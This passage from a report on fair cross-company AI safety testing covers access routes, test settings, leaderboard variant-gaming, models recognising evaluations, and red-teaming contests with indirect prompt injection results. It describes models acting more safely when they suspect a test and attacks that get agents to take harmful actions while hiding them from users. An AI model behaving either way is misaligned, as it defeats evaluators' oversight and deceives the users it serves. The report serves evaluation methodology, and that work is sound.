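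Nobody can simply correct the scores for these problems, because some favoured one company, some favoured the other, and most are of unknown size. The results also dated quickly, because OpenAI released GPT-5 before the reports came out.

### Attempts at a second round

OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a more formal arrangement in 2026. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, summarises the terms that The Information reported. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company access to models that the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones. Each company promised not to keep the other's data from the tests.

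Testing only released models would have been too late to prevent a dangerous release. The promise about data could also make the results harder to check. If it covered the models' answers, neither company could later have regraded them with a better judge or shown them to an outsider.

Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal fell through after reaching the contracts stage. The Information had reported in its headline only that the companies "neared" a deal, so how the talks ended is less certain than the terms of the deal.

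OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since planned a shared safety standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Competition law could be an obstacle when rivals coordinate, but Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet* reported that an OpenAI executive said in September the company saw no need for an exemption. A shared body could remove some of the technical mismatches of 2025, but it would also let three of the companies that outsiders most want to compare write the rules for the comparison.

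### Four routes to access

An organiser can get access by invitation, by buying the product, by swapping with a rival, or by legal power. Each has a cost.

| Route | Independence | Realism | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The company can set conditions | The system may differ from the one customers use | Companies that agree, sometimes including unreleased models |
| Ordinary purchase | The company has no say, but can close the account | Close to what customers get | Anything on sale |
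| Cross-testing | The tester competes with the company it tests | Lower if the companies relax safeguards | Companies willing to swap |
| Legal power | The company cannot simply refuse | Depends on what the regulator asks for | Companies that the law covers |

Inviting companies to take part can get testers access that no customer has. NIST reported that in late 2024 the US and UK government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and gave OpenAI their findings first. The institutes had access only for a limited period, however.

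Companies may also offer different amounts of access. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They could read the full reasoning of the three Claude models, one of which was unreleased, but not that of GPT-5. They also studied whether models could tell a test from real use, and a model's reasoning can contain evidence of this even when its final answer does not. A tester might therefore find more problems in the models of the company that gave more access.

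Invited testers also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, because they may want another invitation. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the evaluators' independence. A company that expects to do badly can also decline to take part, and a ranking of the companies that accepted will then make the industry look better than it is.

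Buying access avoids most of these problems, and the US Government Accountability Office used ordinary products for its covert tests. This route works well for fixed sets of requests. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with a new one on common adversarial techniques. An organiser could run a similar comparison from paid accounts, but it could not test unreleased models or see hidden reasoning, and it might lose an account halfway through.

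Only a public authority can compel a company to take part. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model to check that the company complies with the law, if its documents are not enough to show this, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access through an endpoint or other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies that refuse up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

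This power is much stronger than anything the DEF CON organisers had, but it is meant for enforcing the law against a particular company. The Commission does not have to give several companies the same test or publish their scores side by side. A university or non-profit cannot use the power unless the Commission appoints its experts.

### Terms of service and protection for testers

According to Cattell, one success of the 2023 event was that people could attack the models without breaking any terms of service. Testers who buy their own access often can't be sure of that. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, barred customers from bypassing its safety measures, which is what red teamers try to do. A plain harmful request might also break a company's usage rules, even if the tester only wants to see a refusal. Terms change, so an organiser should read and save the version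 in force on the day testing starts.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, would be a promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research that follows rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. They argued that the companies' existing access programmes were a poor substitute, partly because the companies choose who gets in.

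The second commitment may matter more for a head-to-head test. If one company suspends the organiser after 200 requests and another allows all 1,500 conversations, the results are no longer comparable. This commitment is difficult for companies because a criminal can also claim to be doing research. They could ask testers to register first, but a company could then treat the registered accounts differently. A company's promise also does not bind other companies or public prosecutors.

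Permission to test is also different from permission to publish, as the DEF CON organisers found. If the developers of chatbots A and B agree to take part in the fraud test, the organiser should settle the terms in writing before sending the first request. The terms should let the organiser name both companies and publish every result. They could give each company ten days to point out factual errors, but no veto over publication. Each company should also confirm that the organiser's account runs the same system as a paying customer's. If a company withdraws after testing has begun, the organiser should be free to say so and publish the results it has.

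If B's developer refuses these terms, the organiser can still buy access to B. It should then buy access to A in the same way, because a special account for A might have different filters or request limits, and the test would no longer compare what two ordinary customers get.

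## Putting different systems on equal terms

An organiser who buys both chatbots as an ordinary customer gets equal access to them, but the products may still work very differently. Chatbot A might reason at length before it answers and pass every message through a filter, while B does neither. The organiser has to decide which of these differences belong in the comparison.

### Bare model, endpoint or finished product

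An organiser can test a system at three levels. The bare model is the trained model without any safeguard layer. The endpoint is the access a business pays for when it builds its own app on the model, and the model's developer may run some filters there. The finished product adds the developer's standing instructions, tools and perhaps further filters.

| Level | Question it answers | Whom it favours |
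|---|---|---|
| Bare model | What could people do with the model if the filters failed or a thief copied it? | Developers who train refusals into the model, and developers of weak models |
| Endpoint | What help could a customer get through an app of their own? | Developers who filter all traffic, including traffic from other companies' apps |
| Finished product | What help does an ordinary user get? | Developers with strong filters and cautious standing instructions |

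Models may rank differently when tested alone than when tested with their filters. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave ten models computer security tasks, some mainly useful to defenders and others to attackers. By their main definition of risk, five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything. If some of the closed models' refusals came from filters rather than the models themselves, ranking these systems by refusals would partly rank the filters.

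An organiser can often see which part of a system refused. *UniSAFE* (2026), a test of models that handle images as well as text, counts a system-level refusal when the service blocks the request and returns an error or nothing. It counts a model-level refusal when the model writes an answer that declines. Recording the two separately takes almost no extra work, though a polite message from a filter could be mistaken for a refusal by the model.

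### Why open-weight models are the hard case

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters. Attackers can also remove the refusals the developer trained into it. FAR.AI calls the difference between the official version and this more dangerous one the "safety gap", and reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that the gap was growing.

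The same model may look much safer when a company hosts it, because the company can add its own filter. Anzen Research audited Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, and cautioned that some of the refusal figures partly measured the provider's behaviour. Someone who downloaded K3 would not get the provider's filter.

Whether it is fair to compare a downloaded model with a closed product depends on the claim. The comparison is fair if the claim is about what a determined attacker can get today, because an attacker can download the open-weight model but has to face the closed product's filters. Those filters give the closed product an unfair advantage if the claim is about which company trained its model better. The organiser can avoid choosing between these claims by testing the open-weight model twice, once as a download and once through the developer's own service, and listing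 the two as separate systems. The DEF CON organisers instead had research models and protected products in one pool.

### Testing before and after mitigations

Mitigations are measures a developer takes to make a model safer, such as refusal training and filters. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (July 2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argued that companies should test a model's dangerous abilities before adding mitigations and test the protected system afterwards. The first test shows how dangerous the model could be if somebody found a new jailbreak, retrained the model or stole it, and the second shows whether the mitigations work.

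Testing only a model's capabilities or only its safeguards can mislead. A model may look safe only because it knows too little to be dangerous, and its more capable successor could have weak safeguards. A model with excellent safeguards may still be very dangerous if they fail.

Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI illustrated this with four models. They measured the models' knowledge with a set of chemistry questions, then rewrote those questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

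| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 would have scored the same on a test of knowledge alone, even though GPT-4o gave out the information half the time. Testing only compliance would have shown little difference between o1, Claude and Gemini. Measured on both, o1 appears to be a capable model whose safety depends on its safeguards and on OpenAI keeping its parameters secret.

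The figures are weaker than the argument. The researchers had no access to the models before mitigation, so they used questions harmless enough to get past the filters on the public versions. Their cut-offs for high risk, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, were only illustrative, and all four models are now old.

Most outside organisers face the same lack of access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers testing mitigations both one at a time and as a whole system, so some companies should already have the missing results. But Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had published both kinds of test for o1, while Anthropic had published results only for "low-refusal" versions of Claude, and Google only for the protected Gemini 1.5. An organiser could ask each company for both sets of results and leave a blank in the published comparison for any that declined.

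### The settings to record

Within each level, several settings can change the score.

- The model version can change while the product keeps its name. The organiser should record the exact version, where the developer gives one, and the date of every conversation.
- Reasoning mode can raise or lower a score, since more reasoning is not always safer, as OpenAI found with one attack on Claude.
- System instructions are the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. A finished product comes with its own, but a tester who uses an endpoint has to write some or leave them out.
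- Tools such as web search can supply dangerous details that the model doesn't know.
- The language should be one that the people in the claim would use.
- Price tier matters because a cheaper plan may run a smaller model. In *BLINDSPOT*, Anthropic's smaller model took unsafe actions about ten times as often as its larger one.
- Request limits determine how many attempts an attacker gets in a day. A tester with no limit represents a stronger attacker than any customer could be.

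The organiser can fix a setting or vary it. Testing every combination of two reasoning modes, two price tiers and three languages would mean 12 configurations, raising the fraud test from 1,500 conversations with each chatbot to 18,000. Fixing every setting would keep the number at 1,500, but the organiser could then make claims only about the configuration tested.

### Same settings or recommended settings

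Giving every system the same settings works badly when the systems don't offer the same options. For example, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes runs with reasoning turned down, which meant "minimal" reasoning for GPT-5 and no reasoning for the Claude models.

The same numerical limit can affect two systems differently. Suppose the organiser caps every response at the same length and the reasoning counts towards the cap. A model that reasons briefly will finish its answer, while one that reasons at length may run out of space before it starts its answer. If the judge marks the empty answer as safe, the second model gets credit for refusing when it only ran out of space.

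The alternative is to test each system with the settings its developer recommends. This is closer to what customers get, and no developer can complain that the organiser set its system up wrongly. But a developer could recommend an unusually cautious configuration that hardly any customer uses. The organiser can prevent this by accepting only settings that were public before it announced the test, and preferably those that were the default at that time.

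Many tests use the same settings for every model in some respects and each model's own settings in others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tests assistants for wearable cameras, gives every model the same role and samples the video at the same rate, but keeps each model's own conversation format and default method of choosing words.

Recommended settings are the better choice for a claim about what customers experience. If the claim is about how two companies trained their models, the organiser should make the test conditions as equal as it can. It can also run the main test under one rule and repeat a small sample under the other. If the systems' ranking changes, readers need to see both results.

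### One model name, several endpoints

Besides settings, results can also vary with the hosting company, because many companies can host the same open-weight model and they don't all run it equally well. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 endpoints for six open-weight models with reference runs, for which Artificial Analysis hosted each model itself according to the developer's instructions. The tests covered tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents.

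Of the 103 endpoints, 24 scored statistically below the reference. With 95% confidence intervals, chance alone would explain only two or three of these. Results varied greatly by model. Of the 26 endpoints for GLM-5.3, 10 fell short, the worst at 67.2% of the reference score, while all 22 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched the reference.

Some endpoints cut off long answers, and one such limit reduced GLM-5.3's score on the scientific questions from 63.6% to 7.6%. Other endpoints produced less reasoning at the same requested settings, mishandled the model's instructions to tools, or stopped requests that took too long.

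These tests show that a model's name is not enough to identify a system. They measured accuracy rather than safety, so they don't show that any endpoint refuses fewer harmful requests. In a safety test, a cut-off answer could look harmless, and less reasoning might make a model more or less careful. Organisers who test an open-weight model should name the host and, if possible, run a sample of the requests on their own copy.

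### Versions prepared for the test

A developer can also enter a version of its model that customers never get. The best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Arena measures popularity, but a safety test could have the same problem.

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena's site, behind only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had entered an "experimental" version tuned to please human voters. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The ordinary version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

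Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that "results were fudged a little bit" (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

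A developer can gain an advantage without special tuning by testing many versions and publishing the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before the Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

The advantage comes from chance. If β̂₁ to β̂ₙ are the measured scores of *n* equally good versions, then

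E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ],

which means that the best of several noisy scores is, on average, higher than any single one. Suppose a developer has ten equally safe versions, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and tries each one on a different random set of 500 requests. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. The lowest of ten such results is on average about 1.5 standard errors below the true rate, so the developer can expect to report a failure rate of about 8%.

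Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise.

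The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues used a simulation and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the simulation's spread of scores themselves. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. LMArena's criticism of the simulation seems right, but a safety test that runs only once gets no new votes to correct the error.

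Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the site's rules as of 30 April 2026. A developer that releases a model early to the public on the site must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will sell, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. Scores from before a release remain preliminary until enough new votes come in. But developers may still choose a system prompt, and they may still test several private variants and withdraw them, which Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to stop.

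The organiser of a safety test can avoid most of this by buying access to the public version without telling the developer when testing will start. If the organiser has to accept an early version, it should repeat part of the test with new requests after release.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has already affected some alignment results.

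In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 0.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 highest, at 0.89. Among the closed models, each company's newest did best. Needham and colleagues (2025) reported scores of up to 0.83 on an earlier set of transcripts.

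Small gaps between models on this measure mean little. Li and colleagues found that the models' ranking could change depending on who generated the real conversations, and that the best wording of the question varied by model. They also asked the models directly, which measures what a model can detect when asked but not how often it considers the question unprompted.

Visible reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often models are suspicious. *SayDo* (2026), a test of AI models that control robots, looked for signs of suspicion in hazardous tasks where some reasoning was visible. It found them in 19% of single-turn trials, mostly from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained none, and the GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely for a firm conclusion. DeepSeek's model may be more suspicious than the others, or its developer may let outsiders see more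 of its reasoning.

Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity. Anthropic found signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in one coding test but in under 1% of real conversations.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the trials where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. That could be because the most obvious dangers also look most like tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which stated awareness increased Kimi K2.5's refusals, and another that found little effect in open-weight reasoning models. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) found that telling models about the evaluation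 made their behaviour look safer. But Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, warn that models may comply more readily if they think nothing real is at stake.

If every system recognised tests equally often and reacted in the same way, all the scores would be wrong but the order could still be right. Unequal recognition can reverse the order. Suppose a system fails at rate *u* in real use, recognises a share *r* of test conversations, and fails *d* percentage points less often in those. Its measured failure rate is then

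*m* = *u* − *rd*.

Suppose chatbot A fails 20% of the time in real use and recognises 80% of test conversations as tests, while chatbot B fails 16% of the time and recognises 20%. If both chatbots' failure rates are 10 points lower in the conversations they recognise, A's measured rate is 20 − 8 = 12% and B's is 16 − 2 = 14%. A appears safer, although it is more dangerous to release. Testing more conversations would not correct this, because the error is not due to chance.

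Vishwarupe and colleagues propose giving each system the same tasks in a test-like setting and in one that resembles ordinary use, then comparing its behaviour. An organiser could also tell the system in some conversations that it is being tested. A large change in behaviour would be a warning, but no change could mean either that the system doesn't react to tests or that it had already recognised this one.

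Realistic requests should help too. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that their ability to spot a test depended largely on its format. A fraudster's chatty message is easier to imitate than a plot to take over a laboratory, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) acknowledges that some high-stakes scenarios may inevitably look like tests. For those, Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to the model's internal workings. Anyone can examine an open-weight model this way, but evaluators need the company's permission to examine a closed one.

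### A configuration sheet for chatbots A and B

The sheet below is for the fraud test. The claim concerns ordinary paying customers, so the organiser keeps each product's default settings, except for memory. If a chatbot remembered earlier conversations, the five attempts at each goal would not be independent.

The organiser will send each chatbot up to 15,000 messages for the main test, 300 for the harmless requests and up to 1,200 for the two checks. Over 14 days, that is up to about 1,180 messages a day. A single account doesn't allow that many, so the organiser has permission to use several. If a developer updates its chatbot during the test, the organiser will report the results from before and after the update separately.

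| Setting | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Finished product, web version | Finished product, web version |
| Version | A-4, build of 20 February | B Pro; the site gives no version number |
| Dates | 1–14 March, switching between A and B every hour | Same |
| Price tier | Standard paid plan | Standard paid plan |
| Reasoning | Automatic (default) | Off (default) |
| System instructions | The developer's own; the organiser adds none | Same |
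| Tools | Web search on (default) | No web search on this plan |
| Memory | Off (default is on) | Off (default is on) |
| Language | English | English |
| Request limit | 100 messages every three hours; two accounts | 200 messages a day; six accounts |
| Blocked answers | Count as refusals, with a separate total for blocks by a filter | Same |
| Cut-off answers | Repeat once, then report as missing | Same |
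| Equal-settings check | 60 goals, one conversation each, with reasoning on and web search off | Same |
| Recognition check | 60 goals, one conversation each, after a notice that this is a safety test | Same |
| Developer's written confirmation that the accounts run the public version | Received 25 February | Received 27 February |

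## Running a public contest with hidden model names

The organiser of the fraud test has chosen which systems to test and now needs people to play the fraudster. One option is a public contest with prizes, which produces many more ideas for attacks than a small staff could. But the organiser has less control over who attacks which system and how hard they try, and both affect the scores.

### Who should not know the names

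The DEF CON organisers hid the companies' names from participants in 2023. Judges, analysts and developers can also treat systems unequally if they know too much.

| Group | What they should not know | What they might otherwise do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Which developer's system they are attacking | Spend longer on a company they dislike, or start with tricks they know work on its model | Better attackers may still end up on one system |
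| Judges | Which system gave the answer | Give a company they trust the benefit of the doubt | Some writing styles may still confuse them |
| Analysts | Which scores belong to whom | Drop awkward data, or pick the calculation that suits a favourite | The calculation may be wrong for everyone |
| Developers | When testing happens and from which accounts | Change their filters during the test | They may have prepared beforehand |

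Blinding the analysts takes almost no effort. A colleague replaces the model names with codes and keeps the key until the analysts have finalised their calculations. Developers are the hardest to blind, because an organiser who needs special access or prize money from them has to tell them about the contest.

Hiding the model names also makes the test less realistic, because a real fraudster knows which chatbot he is using and can look up tricks for it. This may make the most popular products look safer than they are, since more tricks for them are in circulation.

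### Assigning attackers to systems

Suppose 60 people with no technical training take part in the fraud test. They type into the organiser's own web page, which passes their messages to chatbot A or B and shows the answers without any branding. The software then does the following:

1. It draws aliases separately for each participant. Chatbot A might be "Heron" for one person and "Falcon" for the next, so a tip that Heron is easy is no use to anybody else.
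2. It gives each participant 25 of the 300 goals, so that five people try every goal.
3. It has each participant try each goal on both chatbots, in random order. People improve with practice, and a fixed order would hurt whichever chatbot always came second.
4. It ends every conversation after ten messages, as the registered claim requires.

That makes 60 × 25 = 1,500 conversations with each chatbot, which is the number the organiser planned, and the same people attack both.

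Many contests let participants choose which model to target. The page then has to show some model first, and people in a hurry may never change it. If everyone saw the same default, that model would get most of the casual attempts. Picking the default at random for each participant prevents this, but participants can still switch models afterwards.

An invented example shows how much free choice can matter. Suppose A and B are equally safe, and skilled attackers succeed in 4% of their attempts on either one while beginners succeed in 1%. If skilled attackers make a share *h* of the attempts on a chatbot, its measured rate is

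4*h* + 1(1 − *h*) = 1 + 3*h* per cent.

Suppose skilled attackers succeed in 4% of their attempts and other attackers in 1%, on both model A and model B. If skilled attackers make 75% of the attempts on A and 25% of those on B, A's rate is 3.25% and B's is 1.75%, so A looks nearly twice as easy to break. Hiding the names does not prevent this, because a skilled attacker can soon find an alias they can break and keep attacking it.

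The GSMA, the trade association for mobile phone operators, removed most of this choice. Under the rules in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, participants spend a 25-minute session on one model and then rotate until each has attacked every model. They still choose their own tasks within a category, so one model could face easier tasks than another. Practice can also affect the results, so the organiser should start different groups on different models.

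Participants who choose their own targets can follow hunches, so they will probably find more flaws than participants working through a list. Finding flaws is often the main purpose of a contest. An organiser who also wants a ranking could hold a compulsory round with assigned targets, rank the systems on that round alone, and then let participants attack whatever they like.

### The 2025 contest

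The security company Gray Swan has run public contests since September 2024. It reported that the first drew 631 participants and about 100,000 attempts on 25 models. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, later recalled that open-source models from Chinese developers often failed within minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic withstood attacks for many hours. He told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that clever attackers could usually break those too within about a day.

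The next large contest tested agents, which are models that can use tools to act for a user. It ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and its results appeared in Gray Swan (2025) that May. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 forbidden behaviours, such as revealing another patient's records while serving as a medical clerk's assistant. About 62,000 attempts succeeded.

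All 22 models failed at least once on every behaviour, so the share of behaviours broken was 100% for each and could not rank them. Gray Swan instead ranked them by successful attacks divided by conversations. The table shows some of the results, and the last column is a recalculation from its figures.

| Model | Conversations | Success rate | Conversations per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 110,089 | 1.47% | 68 |
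| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1.61% | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2.41% | 41 |
| o3 | 13,958 | 2.50% | 40 |
| o3-mini | 72,599 | 4.23% | 24 |
| o3-mini, with more reasoning | 63,831 | 4.75% | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 6.49% | 15 |

Attackers broke every model, but some models took several times as long to break as others. More reasoning was associated with a slightly lower attack success rate for Claude and a slightly higher one for o3-mini.

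Attackers made more attempts on the hardest models than on the easiest ones, perhaps because of how the prizes worked. Participants competed on unique breaks, meaning different combinations of model and behaviour, so someone who had already earned the credit for a weak model had little reason to go back to it. The top five all finished with 924 breaks, which equals 44 behaviours on 21 models, so they had probably broken every combination open to them.

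OpenAI's o3 joined late, which makes its attack success rate hard to compare with the others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, cautions that this may have inflated the figure. Participants had already spent weeks learning what worked, but they also had less time to find weaknesses specific to o3.

A model could also look worse simply because more of its attackers worked through outside material, such as a document the agent reads. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that these attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, against 5.7% for attacks typed straight into the chat. These two rates can't use the same unit as the ranking, since the paper's average for all attacks is 12.7%, while 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%.

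Participants saw aliases instead of the models' real names. Gray Swan lists one star name for each model, such as Polaris for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, which suggests that everyone saw the same aliases. The general rules on Gray Swan's contest site forbid participants to share jailbreaks before the company awards the prizes, but participants could still tell others that a particular model, such as Capella, was weak.

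Seven models kept their star names in the published ranking at the labs' request. They placed between ninth and eighteenth. The models Gray Swan named came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere, xAI, Meta and Mistral. Google DeepMind and Amazon also had models in the contest, but neither company appears by name in the ranking. Some entries were unreleased models, which is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but the hidden names left readers unable to compare two of the eight developers. Written terms like those for the fraud test would prevent this.

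### The contest published in March 2026

Gray Swan's next big comparison dealt only with indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, as a new condition, gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it.

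The contest covered 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or shopping, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a screen. Four of the 41 scenarios belonged to a trial round, which the researchers left out of the model scores. Attackers saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom know so much, so the researchers describe the contest's attack success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. They also asked companies to switch off any separate filters, so the contest tested models rather than finished products.

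The assignment was better than in 2025. Each participant saw a different random set of aliases in alphabetical order, with the first as the default. Participants could then switch freely between models and scenarios.

The 464 participants made 271,588 different attempts on 13 models. After each attempt, the participant could look at the agent's response and decide whether to submit it for judging. Participants submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of all attempts. The published ranking uses the success rate per attempt.

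| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 12,000 | 19,600 |
| Attack success rate per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts per success | about 200 | about 12 |
| Share of 37 behaviours broken at least once | 35.1% | 100% |

These were the best and worst of the 13 models. Anthropic's other two models had attack success rates close to Opus's, at 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models also had low rates. Attack success seemed to depend more on a model's developer than on its ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini (8.5%) as on Kimi (4.8%). Across all 13 models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance.

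The share of behaviours broken separated the models in this contest, but it depends heavily on how much effort attackers put in. Gemini received about 60% more attempts than Opus. That difference is unlikely to explain why attackers broke every behaviour on Gemini but failed to break 24 on Opus, though it would matter if the results were closer.

### Whether the order reflects the models or the attackers

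Dziemian and colleagues argue, with some good evidence, that the models' ranking reflects differences between the models rather than uneven effort by the attackers. The ranking stayed largely the same throughout the contest. Most models faced 130 to 160 different attackers, and models with more attackers did not clearly have higher attack success rates. Every model except GPT-5.1 also received enough attempts for attackers to find what worked.

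The stable order is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gemini would have stayed at the bottom throughout the contest if the best attackers had consistently preferred to attack it.

Models with similar numbers of attackers may still have faced different attackers. With 130 to 160 attackers per model, the average participant tried only about four of the 13. Dziemian and colleagues found that the top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, an average of nearly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the other 414. The comparison therefore depends on how those 50 divided their time among the models, which the number of attackers per model does not show.

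One inventive participant can also change several models' scores at once. The researchers found a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one person, that covered 21 scenarios and nine models. The number of successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when reusable attacks like these appeared. A model that this person had not attacked would have looked safer.

The configurations differed too:

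- Reasoning was off for most models, to be fair to those that cannot reason at length, but on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5.
- Three models cannot read images, so nobody could attack them in the scenarios with a screen. Gemini did particularly badly there, at 16.2%.
- GPT-5.1 joined at the start of the second main round, so its score comes from a different set of scenarios.

None of these factors is big enough to overturn the main result. Even without the screen scenarios, Gemini would have had the highest rate, though by much less. Reasoning may have helped Gemini resist attacks, because Kimi K2 resisted them slightly better in a later test with reasoning on than with it off. Skill could explain the whole gap only if the people attacking Gemini were about 17 times as successful as those attacking Opus, which is unlikely because the same 50 people did most of the attacking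 in the contest.

Small gaps are harder to interpret. The difference between Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) could come from the reasoning setting or from a few keen participants. Margins of error that treat every attempt as independent will also be too narrow when one person makes thousands of attempts.

An analyst could use the data for a stronger check by comparing two models using only the participants who attacked both on the same scenarios. This would remove most of the effect of differences in participants' skill.

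### Rerunning the successful attacks

To address the problem another way, the researchers took 2,679 of the successful attacks, up to nine for each model and scenario, and ran them against all 13 models and two others. This time nobody could choose a target, and every model faced the same attacks, except that models that could not read images skipped the screen scenarios.

Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, was no longer the worst, since Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B was at 53% and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier at 51%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, was at 16%, much better than its predecessor.

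These rates are far higher than in the contest because every attack on the list had already worked on something, so the order of the models matters more than the rates themselves. Opus 4.5 was the hardest to break under both methods, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest only in the contest. The claim that Opus was the hardest to break is therefore much safer than the claim that Gemini was the easiest. Gemini's rate was still roughly 18 times Opus's in the rerun, compared with 17 times in the contest, but the models around Gemini changed position.

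The rerun has its own bias in favor of strong models, because most of its attacks came from weak ones, which had more successful attacks to choose from. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 344 and Opus 4.5 only 44. Attacks that worked on a weak model often failed on a strong one. None of those that had broken Qwen worked on Opus, while the 44 that had broken Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. The researchers could have reduced this bias by giving each source model equal weight.

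A contest is also valuable because people adapt to the system in front of them, and a fixed list leaves that out. Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had broken. About half or more worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The contest judged each attempt only once, so some of the successes were due to luck.

### Sponsors who are also contestants

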